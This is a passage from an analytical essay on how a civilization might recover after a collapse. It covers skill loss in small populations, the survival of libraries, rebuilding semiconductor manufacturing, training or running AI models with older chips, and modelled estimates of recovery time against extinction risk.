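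A population can also lose skills simply because it is too small, according to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Rodriguez describes Henrich's comparison of learning to photocopying, in which each copy is usually a little worse than the original. A large group will still have a few learners who outdo their teacher through effort or a good idea, and the next generation can learn from them, whereas a small group may have none.

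Henrich put this into a mathematical model in 2004. A number of learners, N, all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short of the teacher by an amount *a*, and *b* measures how widely the results vary. For a distribution in which a few learners do much better than the rest, the best learner's skill will differ from the teacher's by, on average,

change per generation = *b* × (ln N + 0.577) − *a*

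where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that *a* is 7 and *b* is 1, in arbitrary units. With 300 learners, the best one ends up about 0.7 below the teacher, and the skill declines again in the next generation. With 1,000 learners, the best one ends up about 0.5 above the teacher, so the skill improves. The break-even point is about 620 learners. For a harder skill, with *a* at 10, it is about 12,000.

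N counts only the people who learn the skill and can copy its best practitioner, so it is much smaller than the population. A town of 10,000 might have 100 people learning metalwork. On these invented numbers, the town's metalwork would get worse, but if ten such towns exchanged apprentices, they would have 1,000 learners and their metalwork would improve. So 80 million survivors could lose complicated crafts if they lived in isolated groups, then start to regain them once the groups began to trade and travel. Good manuals would make copying more accurate. If they reduced *a* from 7 to 5, the break-even point would fall from 620 learners to about 80.

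Henrich's main evidence comes from Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Its people, who numbered only a few thousand when Europeans arrived, had some of the simplest tools known from any society. Archaeologists have found that their ancestors made bone tools and ate fish but gave up both several thousand years ago, and neither practice returned before Europeans colonized the island. Henrich argued that the population was too small and isolated to keep its more difficult skills.

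Critics doubt that the Tasmanians lost these things by accident. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that their tools were adequate for the way they lived, and that differences in hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on the environment than on population size. The Tasmanians might have chosen to stop fishing if seals and wallabies gave them more food for less work. Nobody can settle this from the bones and tools that remain.

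The model could still be right about other places, but nobody has measured *a* and *b* for a craft like precision machining, so it can't predict how many people rebuilders would need. Simulations of collapse have a similar problem. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, assume that between 20% and 90% of a civilization's technology survives each collapse, depending on the scenario, and they acknowledge that these values don't come from observation.

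### Libraries and their readers

Written knowledge is much harder to wipe out, because so many copies exist. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. About 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

Others have reached a similar conclusion. According to a passage from *The Precipice* that Rodriguez reproduces, James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked his chief librarian after the Second World War how to preserve a record of civilization. Conant suggested burying about ten copies in different places, and the librarian drew up a plan to microfilm 500,000 volumes. They dropped the idea, partly because they thought libraries in university towns would survive anyway.

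Records that survived the catastrophe would still have to last until people could use them. Publishers printed most books from the mid-nineteenth century to the late twentieth on acidic paper, which often turns brittle within about a century. Acid-free paper can last for several centuries if people keep it dry. Hard drives and memory chips usually fail within years or decades, and reading them takes a working computer. If fire, damp and neglect destroyed 1% of the remaining libraries each year, about 530 of the 80,000 would be left after 500 years and three or four after 1,000.

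Survivors who stayed literate could avoid this by copying the books they needed. Rodriguez thinks they could make paper from wood pulp, and build a printing press once they had relearned metalworking. The danger is a long period in which few people can read the books or see any use for them. Nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs for about 1,400 years, although they covered temples that anyone could visit.

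The books' contents matter too. Rodriguez's count doesn't separate research libraries from small school libraries. Lewis Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that libraries aren't organized for people starting from nothing. A textbook might explain how a factory makes something today, but not the simpler methods that people would need first. The most detailed article on the gas laser that Collins found had scale drawings and the manufacturers' part numbers for the electronics, but the part numbers would be useless without manufacturers to order from. The first laboratory to follow the article began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements.

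Some knowledge is much easier to pass on in writing. Dartnell's favourite example is germ theory, along with instructions for making a microscope so people can see germs for themselves. While researching his book, he made glass from sand, seashells and soda ash in a weekend. He thinks a proper guide to rebuilding would lead readers from simple techniques to advanced ones, with different starting points depending on how much they had lost.

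The interview also mentions a proposal for "civilizational recovery drills", in which people would try to rebuild important technology using only the tools and knowledge that survivors would have. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that has since closed, wanted to pay for these drills. The laser study suggests the drills would be valuable, because people who write a manual often can't tell what they have left out until somebody tries to follow it.

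### One toaster

Even complete instructions for one product would leave out most of what it takes to make it. The designer Thomas Thwaites set out to build an electric toaster from raw materials. He smelted the metal himself and tried to make plastic from oil. According to Long Now, his toaster worked for thirty seconds. A shop can sell a toaster cheaply because thousands of people have already made the wire, the steel and the machines that shape them.

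The writer Kevin Kelly describes technologies as networks in which each one needs others. For example, it takes a hammer to make a saw, and a saw to cut the wood for the hammer's handle. People get around this by starting with worse tools. Rodriguez writes that survivors could build a crude kiln from wood-fired bricks, then use it to fire bricks for a better one. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and others have since done the same.

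Thwaites was also working alone. A town could have one person smelting, another drawing wire and a third making the case, and each would improve with practice. But the town would have to feed them and find buyers for what they made. Long Now's director, Alexander Rose, makes a related argument about ruins, that an aqueduct is worthless without a society to maintain it.

### How long relearning might take

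Losing skills seems more likely to delay recovery by generations than to prevent it permanently. People relearned how to make concrete, stone tools and Fogbank without a teacher who knew the whole process. They could do so because they had a reason to experiment and the means to keep going.

Recovery could still take a very long time, because rebuilders would have to learn many skills in order. If they had to relearn forty techniques one after another and each took five years, as the atomic bomb did in Britain, they would need 200 years, or about eight generations. If each took twenty years, as the sapphire measurements did, they would need 800 years. A large population could work on several techniques at once, while a small one might lose some of them again and have to start over.

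The loss would be permanent only if survivors remained too few or too isolated to keep difficult skills, or never had a use for them. Either condition could last a very long time, but would probably end if the population grew and trade returned. This conclusion is strongest for metalworking, basic chemistry and simple machines, which individuals and small teams have already rebuilt from very little. It is weaker for chip factories, which depend on far more specialized skills than any of the examples here.

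## Whether advanced chips could be made again

A chip is a piece of silicon with many tiny electrical switches, called transistors, wired together on its surface. According to APNIC Labs, chips had tens of transistors in the early 1960s, and some now have about 100 billion. Most estimates of recovery end at a stage before a society could make even the early chips.

### How companies make a frontier chip

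Engineers design the circuit with software that places and connects the transistors, because nobody could draw billions of them by hand. Manufacturing starts with extremely pure silicon. Producers heat quartz with carbon in an electric furnace to get crude silicon. They turn this into a liquid compound, distil it, and convert it back into solid silicon with less than about one foreign atom in a billion. They melt this silicon and dip a small seed crystal into it. As they slowly pull the seed out, silicon freezes onto it and forms one large crystal, which they slice into wafers.

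A factory then builds the circuit on each wafer in layers. Machines coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and use lithography to project a pattern onto it. They wash away part of the photoresist, then etch the exposed areas, deposit new material there, or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. Each new pattern must align with the one below to within a few millionths of a millimetre. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures of more than 1,000 steps and up to 500 specialized chemicals.

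With so many steps, each one has to work almost every time. If a chip had a 99% chance of getting through each of 1,000 steps undamaged, only one in about 23,000 would work. At 99.9% per step, 37% would work, and at 99.99%, about 90%.

The finest patterns on chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A laser produces this light by hitting tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Jacobs writes in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that the German company Carl Zeiss takes months to make and align the mirrors.

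The last stage is packaging, which used to mean putting a finished chip in a protective case. According to Tufts University, it was once the simplest and least important part of chipmaking. An AI chip now needs advanced packaging to join its processor to stacks of fast memory.

Very few companies can do each of these jobs. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives these market shares as of July 2026:

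| Stage | Main suppliers | Combined share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | 74% |
| Silicon wafers | Five companies, including Shin-Etsu and SUMCO | 90% |
| Factory tools, such as deposition and etching machines | Five companies, including Applied Materials and Lam Research | 70% |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Most advanced processors | Factories in Taiwan, mainly TSMC's | 92% |
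| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 100% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% |

There are also few factories. Most AI chips use versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *The Global Semiconductor Ecosystem*, an unsigned industry overview, puts the cost of an advanced factory at $15 billion to $25 billion. PwC's *American semiconductors* (2025) counts $348 billion in private commitments for 18 American projects, a similar average of about $19 billion each.

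The semiconductor industry directly employed roughly two million people in 2021. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis* reports a trade association's projection that the industry will need another million skilled workers by 2030. These figures don't include the teachers, builders, farmers and doctors who support those workers.

None of the companies involved could make advanced chips alone. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that chip factories depend on foreign tools and materials, and that the toolmakers depend on specialized parts from other countries. Companies don't always know what they depend on. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* gives an example from the car industry. Carmakers had several suppliers of metallic paint, and discovered only after the 2011 tsunami in Japan that all of those suppliers bought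 pigment from the same factory.

### The case for a lasting barrier

Chipmakers sell to the whole world, and a much smaller population might be unable to pay for the industry. *The Global Semiconductor Ecosystem* gives the industry's projected revenue for 2026 as $760 billion, a little over $90 per person. If 80 million survivors had to support an industry of the same size, it would cost each of them $9,500 a year. They would need far fewer chips, but designing a processor or developing a lithography machine costs about the same whether a company sells a thousand or a million.

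The consulting firm BCG and the American chipmakers' association SIA (2021) credit worldwide specialization with the industry's continual improvements in cost and performance. In a separate submission to the US government, SIA (2021) wrote that chipmaking is now so complex that no country or company can do it alone. The association was arguing for more investment in American chipmaking, so it had reason to stress the difficulty, but the market shares support its description of the industry today.

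Guesses at the minimum population needed to maintain the current level of technology vary widely. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that it would take between 100 million and one billion people, according to Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* Part of his reasoning, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, is that civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists, and that a field with just 500 experts has to train 20 new ones a year, as well as their future teachers. In a conversation about space colonies, recorded in *Charles Stross*, he said industrial civilization probably requires a billion people or more.

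*Minimum Population to Support High Tech?* (2013), a blog post specifically about advanced chips, makes a lower guess of 30 to 50 million people, including at least one urban area of three to five million. It also argues that most of these people would have to be rich enough to buy electronics, because nobody would build a chip factory to sell only a few computers, so a small elite living off millions of poor farmers couldn't support one.

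In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* (2025), the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q, argues from history. The OECD countries made nearly everything a modern economy needed in the late twentieth century, and their combined population didn't reach a billion until 1980. He concludes that a billion people would be enough. However, the best processors of 1980 had fewer than 100,000 transistors, so the OECD's history doesn't show how many people it takes to make today's chips. He estimates that about 600 million people today could produce what the United States consumes, including most information technology. One commenter thinks automation could eventually reduce the minimum to between 500,000 and a million.

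Nobody in this debate has counted the jobs involved, so the range from half a million to a billion people mostly reflects uncertainty. Even the highest figure would be a permanent barrier only if something kept the population small, such as poor harvests or a lasting preference for small families. At 1% growth a year, 80 million survivors would become a billion in about 250 years.

Low birth rates might not quickly leave a rebuilt world with too few people to make advanced chips. Quiggin cites projections in which world population halves every century after 2100. If a rebuilt world peaked at a billion people and then shrank at that rate, it would take about 330 years to fall to 100 million, which is several times as long as people have been making chips.

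A second argument for a barrier is that chipmakers use each generation of chips to make the next. Design software needs powerful computers, and a lithography machine needs fast processors to position the wafer. If all of these failed together, survivors couldn't simply restart with slightly older machines. Manheim notes that companies throw away old equipment, scrap old production lines, and lose older techniques when workers leave. Contrary Research's *Building an American TSMC* quotes a similar complaint from Andy Grove, a former head of Intel, who said in 2010 that moving factories abroad had broken "the chain of experience" on which new technology depends.

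A small industry would also be easier to disrupt. Manheim gives a formula for a system that needs every one of its *N* parts. If each part fails independently with probability *F*, then

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *F*)^*N*

Suppose a small society can support only one supplier for each of 100 essential inputs, and each supplier has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails that year is 63%. Stocks and substitutes can keep production going when a supplier fails. Hurricane Helene raised fears of a quartz shortage but barely affected chip markets, according to TechInsights' *Chip Wars*. But a new industry with one factory and little money would have smaller stocks and fewer substitutes.

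### China's attempt to catch up

China's effort to build its own EUV machines is the best current test of how quickly people can recreate advanced chipmaking without its original suppliers. In 2018, the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block sales of ASML's EUV machines to China. Jacobs, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that a team in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype could produce EUV light but hadn't yet made working chips. The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

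Others expect it to take longer. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. The Chinese startup Langdao Silex has a separate prototype light source and promises a commercial version in three to five years, but the prototype's reported performance is far below what a factory needs. One of the experts, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, says he has yet to hear of anyone mass-producing chips with an older type of lithography machine that China announced a few years ago.

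China is making faster progress on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reports plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, although they still need testing and remain well behind ASML's. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five machines with ASML's output of 130 a year.

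China has 1.4 billion people, excellent universities, working examples to take apart and engineers who helped build the originals. If it needs ten or twenty years to copy ASML's EUV machine, survivors with none of these advantages could need centuries. However, China is trying to compete with ASML as soon as possible, while rebuilders could take much longer and accept worse machines. A Chinese EUV machine finished in 2050 would fail commercially, but it would still show that a second group of people could build one.

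### Starting again with simple chips

Rebuilders could begin with simpler methods than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. The first chipmakers, who had no chips to help them, cut circuit patterns by hand from sheets of plastic film and shrank them photographically. They also didn't need hundreds of specialized suppliers. Accenture's *Semiconductor Value Chain Report* says that through the 1970s a few integrated companies handled software, hardware, equipment and manufacturing themselves. The worldwide division of labour came later, partly because it was cheaper.

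In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made chips with 100 transistors each in his parents' garage. Their smallest features were about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, similar to those of Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, which had 2,300 transistors. His work shows that one person can learn the patterning and etching, but he did not start from raw materials. He bought pure chemicals, second-hand laboratory equipment, and factory-made wafers that already had some of the layers on them.

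A university laboratory can make more advanced chips than a garage can. For small-scale production, Japanese researchers have developed a set of narrow machines that process wafers half an inch across, one at a time, without a large clean room. A society that needed only a few thousand chips could use tools like these instead of building a factory for millions. It would still have to make the tools' motors, pumps, lenses and electronics, which today come from ordinary suppliers.

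Survivors could also learn from old chips. An ordinary microscope can easily show the parts of a 1970s processor, though not the much smaller parts of a modern one. Enthusiasts photographed the MOS 6502, a processor from 1975 with about 3,500 transistors, and reconstructed its entire circuit from the pictures. Rebuilders who did the same would learn how the transistors were connected, but not how to purify the silicon or how hot to run the furnace.

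They would need textbooks or experiments for that, and having to learn skills nobody had written down would slow them, as it slowed the laser builders Collins studied. But they could skip much of the original search, because they would know from the start that silicon works better than germanium for most purposes, that light can print a chip's patterns, and that making transistors smaller keeps improving chips for decades.

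Between 1971 and 2017, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 2,300 to 21 billion, which is about 23 doublings in 46 years. At a tenth of that rate, rebuilders would take 460 years to make the same progress. The original pace was possible because each generation of chips sold well enough to pay for the next. A poorer world might stop for a long time at chips that were good enough for radios and telephones.

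Latecomers to chipmaking have caught up before. TechInsights notes that Taiwan and South Korea had no semiconductor industry in the 1970s and now lead the world in manufacturing. China was then only about four years behind the West. Taiwan and South Korea could buy foreign machines and sell to foreign customers, which rebuilders couldn't do. Even so, the two countries' success makes it hard to believe that only one society could ever have learned the skills.

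### How old the chips could be

Rebuilders might not need today's best chips to make AI. The amount of computing that goes into training a model is its training compute, which researchers count in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Outside estimates for GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023, are about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The time needed to do that much arithmetic is

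time = *C* / (*n* × *p* × *u*)

where *C* is the training compute, *n* is the number of chips, *p* is each chip's peak speed, and *u* is the share of that speed the training actually uses.

Summit, an American supercomputer that opened in 2018, had 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips, each capable of up to 125 trillion operations a second. If training used 40% of that speed, Summit would have needed about 170 days to train GPT-4. The 40% is optimistic, since Summit wasn't built for training models like GPT-4 and its chips had little memory by current standards. At 10%, training would have taken almost two years.

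TSMC made Nvidia's V100 chip without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. A rebuilt industry could therefore train a model like GPT-4 without recreating EUV machine production, the most concentrated stage of the present supply chain. It would still need deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which China is only now starting to produce for itself.

Training GPT-4 would be far harder with much older chips. Intel's Pentium Pro, a common processor of the mid-1990s, could do about 200 million operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, 27,648 of them would take 290,000 years to train GPT-4. To finish in ten years, rebuilders would need about 790 million. When the Pentium Pro was in common use, the world bought roughly 100 million personal computers a year. At 35 watts each, the processors alone would draw 28 gigawatts, more than the Three Gorges Dam can produce.

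But rebuilders would use special chips for this job instead of ordinary processors if they could design them. AI chips are several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary processors at AI work, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). If rebuilders with 1990s factories could make a special chip just 100 times as fast as a Pentium Pro, they could train GPT-4 in ten years with about eight million of them. That would be a huge project, but a large country could attempt it if its leaders cared enough.

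Better training methods would reduce the work further. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that pace continued for the four years after OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, matching GPT-4 would now take 64 times less compute. Given the range in the estimate, the reduction could be anywhere from about 11 times to nearly 800 times.

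These savings might be much smaller for rebuilders with weak computers. Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the measured gain between 2012 and 2023 came from improvements that help large training runs far more than small ones. Some newer methods also train a model on the output of a bigger one, which rebuilders would have to build first. They therefore could not count on the savings in the middle column below, which shows what good methods might achieve.

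| Chips, at 40% use | GPT-4 with 2022 methods | Same performance with 64 times less compute | A model needing 100 times GPT-4's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27,648 V100s | 170 days | Under 3 days | 46 years |
| 27,648 Pentium Pros | 290,000 years | 4,500 years | 29 million years |
| 8 million special chips, each as fast as 100 Pentium Pros | 10 years | 2 months | 1,000 years |

The last column matters most for advanced AI, because GPT-4 couldn't do most of the intellectual work people do. If a model that could do so needed 100 times as much compute, rebuilders could train it in 170 days with about 2.8 million V100s, which would draw around 830 megawatts. They would need far more chips than Summit had, but not better ones. With the special 1990s chips, the same training would take a thousand years, or ten years with 800 million chips.

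Chips from 1971 would be far too slow to train advanced AI. Intel's 4004 could carry out about 90,000 simple instructions a second. Even if each instruction counted as a floating-point operation and training methods were 64 times more efficient, training a GPT-4-level model in ten years would take more than ten billion of these chips.

Besides doing arithmetic, the chips have to exchange results constantly, so millions of slow chips would need an enormous network, and many would be idle most of the time. Rebuilders would also need trillions of words of digital text and a great deal of extra computing for experiments before the final training run. A realistic minimum for advanced AI is probably closer to the chips of the 2010s than to those of the 1990s. Rebuilders could make 2010s chips without reaching the last and most difficult stage of chipmaking.

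### Surviving chips

After a shallow collapse, people might not have to make chips at first. Twenty thousand of Nvidia's H100s, a data-centre chip from 2022, could train GPT-4 in about a month at 40% of their peak speed. Survivors who kept one large data centre intact could start such a training run as soon as they had the power, the cooling and the people to run it.

Chips in heavy use wouldn't last long enough for a slow recovery. The Chip Letter reports that the largest AI companies expect to use theirs for four to six years, while others think two or three is more realistic. However, these estimates reflect competition more than wear, because companies replace chips when better ones arrive.

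Failure rates can help estimate how long existing chips would keep working. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in the processors and their memory had interrupted a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s about 220 times. If each interruption had meant a dead chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed per year. At that rate, 39% would still work after ten years and less than 1% after fifty. But some of the interruptions probably had a simple fix, and survivors of a collapse could run the chips more gently or keep some switched off as spares.

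Chips wear out partly through electromigration, in which the current slowly pushes metal atoms out of place until a wire breaks. In a thought experiment that TechSpot describes, a researcher known as LaurieWired imagines that nobody can make another chip. Advanced processors start to fail first because their wires are very thin. Thirty years later, people rely on machines like those of the 1970s and 1980s. Some older processors could last for thousands of years. The programmer John Carmack replied that much of the world could run on outdated hardware if people wrote more efficient software.

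LaurieWired's figures are guesses, but some old chips do last. The computers on the two Voyager space probes, which NASA launched in 1977, were still working more than 45 years later. When a memory chip failed on one probe, engineers moved the software it held elsewhere. The sturdiest chips are also the slowest, which makes them the least useful for AI. They could still control machine tools, run a telephone exchange, or help engineers design the first new chips.

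Most of the chips that survivors found would be older kinds. Wong and Plummer report that less than 5% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2019 was for the most advanced processes, those below ten nanometres. They also point out that a working system needs memory and storage as well as processors. Even good AI chips would be useless without compatible circuit boards, power supplies and software.

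Surviving factories might help more than surviving chips, if people could reach and use them. Arthur D. Little reports that China and Taiwan have more than 70% of the foundry capacity for older chips, so a war in that region could destroy most of it at once. A factory also can't run for long without deliveries of gas, chemicals and spare parts. Survivors might be able to keep making chips from stocks for a few years, and to keep learning from the machines for much longer.

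### Stored AI models

Survivors might also inherit trained AI models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. A large model can take up about 700 gigabytes, and a small but useful one less than five, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Thousands of people already have copies. But companies keep the weights of many of the best models secret, and survivors might find only encrypted drives in a ruined data centre.

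Rebuilders could use an inherited model decades before they could train one, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. A model with eight billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. One Pentium Pro would take 200 seconds per token, or about 17 hours for a reply of 300 tokens. A thousand working together could in principle produce the same reply in a minute. If engineers compressed the model to four gigabytes, it would fit in about 500 memory chips from the late 1990s.

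If someone had openly released an advanced AI system before the collapse, survivors could have advanced AI again without training a model. They would need powerful computers to run it, but probably not a new supply of frontier chips.

A stored model could teach well by explaining a textbook in simpler words, translating it, or suggesting how to make an acid without the equipment the book requires. That would fill some of the gaps Dartnell sees in ordinary libraries. The model could also write software for new machines and check engineers' calculations.

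The model would, however, make mistakes that beginners would find hard to spot. A model trained mostly on text also knows little about skills that people never wrote down. For example, it might have repeated the published circuit diagram for Collins's laser without mentioning the length of the wire. But a laboratory could describe its failed attempts to the model and ask for possible causes, which it couldn't do with a book. People could use recovery drills to test how much this helps.

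Published methods are easier to preserve. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is about fifteen pages long. A few shelves of papers and textbooks could explain how to train a model much like those of the early 2020s. Leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, so rebuilders would have to rediscover more of what came later.

The weights need a longer-lasting medium than hard drives or memory chips. Manufacturers usually rate magnetic tape for about 30 years, and photographic film lasts longer. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of computer code on 186 reels of film in a former coal mine in Svalbard, and it expects the film to last 1,000 years. At the same density, a 700-gigabyte model would fit on six or seven reels.

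The usefulness of such an archive would depend on how long people went without computers. If a few towns kept some running, they could copy the models onto new drives and use the models while rebuilding everything else. If all the computers failed, people would have to learn to make chips, memory and a film scanner before they could read the first reel. By then they would have repeated several decades of chipmaking development on their own, and the model could help only with later advances.

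## Estimates of how long recovery takes and how often it succeeds

The delays estimated so far each cover one part of rebuilding, such as 200 years to relearn forty crafts one after another, or 460 years to repeat the progress in chips at a tenth of the original speed. A few people have tried to estimate how long industry as a whole would take to return, and the chance that extinction or a second collapse comes first. Their estimates of the time range from ten years to tens of thousands of years. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how severe the collapse is and how much survivors would inherit.

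### Rodriguez's waiting times

Rodriguez considers a severe case in which people have lost both farming and industry, and everyone who remembers the old world has died. Humans took 200,000 to 300,000 years to build a technological society, so she treats 250,000 years as a rough upper limit on recovery time. But she expects farming to return within years, so recovery would take only about as long as the move from farming to industry.

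Since only one industrial revolution has happened, nobody can average several waits. Rodriguez instead assumes that the right conditions turn up at random, with the same small chance every year. The probability of still waiting after *t* years is then

P(wait longer than *t*) = e^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the average wait. For her best guess, she supposes that Britain's timing was typical, so that half of all re-runs of history would have produced industry by the time Britain did. She gets an average of 10,000 years, and in 90% of re-runs industry arrives between 500 and 30,000 years after farming. For her pessimistic guess, she supposes that Britain was lucky and only 10% of re-runs would have been as quick. The average becomes 90,000 years, with a 90% range of 4,400 to 280,000.

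The two averages are slightly inconsistent, because an average of 10,000 years implies that Britain industrialized about 6,900 years after farming began, while 90,000 implies about 9,500. If we count from the end of the last glacial period, roughly 11,500 years before the industrial revolution, the averages should be about 17,000 and 109,000 years. This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties.

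Rodriguez then divides each average by her multipliers for surviving knowledge, population growth, materials, institutions and attitudes to technology. Their product ranges from about 2.7 to 90.

| | Average wait with no head start | With the largest head start (90 times faster) | With the smallest (2.7 times faster) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best guess | 10,000 years | 110 years | 3,700 years |
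| Pessimistic guess | 90,000 years | 1,000 years | 33,000 years |

According to a note in her draft, she added the multipliers, but only multiplying them gives her range. Adding them gives a total between 8.6 and 17.5.

Each end of that range requires all five multipliers to be at their highest or all at their lowest, which is unlikely if they vary independently. The geometric midpoint of the range is about 16. Dividing by 16 gives average waits of roughly 640 years for the best guess and 5,700 for the pessimistic one. An unlucky civilization could wait much longer. If the average wait is 3,700 years, for example, there is a 5% chance of waiting more than 11,000.

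The result also depends heavily on her speculative multiplier for institutions. Without it, the best guess becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years and the pessimistic guess 10,000 to 165,000.

Some readers of her draft thought recovery would be faster. One estimated about 200 years. Survivors would need at most a century to reach something like ancient Athens, a farming society rich enough for some people to study, and about another century to industrialize with the help of relics and diagrams. Another reader expected most collapses to leave people with technology from well into the twentieth century within ten years. About 80% of ancient Greeks farmed, compared with 1% or 2% of Americans today. If American farmers became ten times less productive, each would still feed several times as many people as a Greek farmer did.

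That comparison holds only while farmers have fuel, fertilizer and spare parts for their tractors, all of which come from the industry that has just collapsed. The second reader was also imagining a collapse that billions of people survive. The 200-year estimate is harder to dismiss because it starts from hunting and gathering, as Rodriguez does, and falls within her best-guess range, though it requires nearly everything to go well.

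### Recovery against extinction

Survivors have to stay alive during the wait. Suppose that extinction has a chance of 1/*Te* each year and recovery a chance of 1/*Tr*, where *Te* and *Tr* are the average waits for each. Whichever happens first settles the outcome, and the chance that it is recovery equals recovery's share of the total yearly chance:

P(recover first) = (1/*Tr*) / (1/*Tr* + 1/*Te*) = *Te* / (*Te* + *Tr*)

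This is the same calculation that gave rebuilders a five-in-six chance of eventually succeeding when each century brought a 5% chance of success and a 1% chance of extinction.

Rodriguez uses a 2019 paper on natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall for *Te*. They conclude from our species' survival for at least 200,000 years that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The longer record of the genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, suggests a chance below 1 in 870,000.

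| Average wait for recovery | Extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 years | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 years | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 3,700 years | 79% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 33,000 years | 30% | 72% | 96% |
| 300,000 years | 4% | 22% | 74% |

Rodriguez reports 97% where this table has 96%, and 32% where it has 30%. Her figures match the formula exactly if the smallest head start makes recovery 3 times faster instead of 2.7 times, which shortens the longest wait to 30,000 years. Her summary gives a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery, but that range uses only the lowest extinction risk.

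Choosing that risk is reasonable because all three risks are upper limits rather than estimates. A yearly chance of 1 in 14,000 would make it very surprising that our species is still here. The record also applies fairly well to small groups of survivors, since early humans lived in small groups without medicine. But early humans didn't face the effects of a previous civilization, such as extreme warming or an engineered disease that kept returning. Survivors could therefore face a higher risk than the record suggests, at least for the first few centuries.

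### A recovery chance that never reaches zero

Rodriguez also calculates the chance of recovery if the only deadline is the end of life on Earth, in about a billion years. It rounds to 100% in every case, even when the average wait is 300,000 years, because the formula makes recovery nearly certain given enough time, however hard rebuilding is.

This follows from the assumption that the yearly chance of recovery stays constant and above zero. A permanent barrier would make it zero, so the calculation can't tell us whether one exists. A simple correction is to add the probability *b* that a barrier blocks recovery for good:

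P(recover) = (1 − *b*) × *Te* / (*Te* + *Tr*)

| Probability of a permanent barrier | Recovery chance with a 110-year wait | With a 33,000-year wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 99.99% | 96% |
| 5% | 95% | 92% |
| 20% | 80% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 48% |

Both columns use an extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year. Shortening the wait from 33,000 years to 110 raises the chance of recovery by less than four percentage points, while raising *b*, the probability of a barrier, from 5% to 20% lowers it by about fifteen. Most of Rodriguez's calculation is spent estimating the wait, which hardly affects the result. Estimating *b* requires evidence about fuel, metal, skills and chips.

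A long delay would be some evidence against eventual recovery, but it would be strong evidence only if there had been good reason to expect recovery much sooner. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that a barrier prevents recovery, and expects an average wait of 3,700 years if there is no barrier. After 10,000 years without recovery, their probability of a barrier should rise to about 62%. If they had expected an average wait of 33,000 years, it should rise only to about 13%.

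People could also fail to recover even if recovery always remained possible. Suppose the chance of recovery is 1 in 1,000 in the first year and halves every thousand years, as metal rusts, books decay and fewer people can read them. Over all future years, these chances add up to about 1.44, so the probability of never recovering is e^(−1.44), or 24%. If the yearly chance stopped falling at 1 in 100,000, people would eventually recover unless they went extinct first.

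A forum post, *Existential risk modelling with continuous time markov*, discusses the weaknesses of this type of model and compares it with alternatives. The assumption of a constant recovery rate would be doubtful after a collapse, because the real rate could fall as the remains of the old world became less useful, or rise as forests grew back and the population grew. The chance of recovery could fall for centuries and then rise, so a model with one constant rate is a poor guide to how likely a very long recovery is.

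### Timing the stages of history

Florian Jehn, whose review of collapse research gave the figure of 2,000 years for the first farming, estimates that going from hunting and gathering to a modern developed country takes about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He divides the process into three stages and looks at how long each usually took where it happened.

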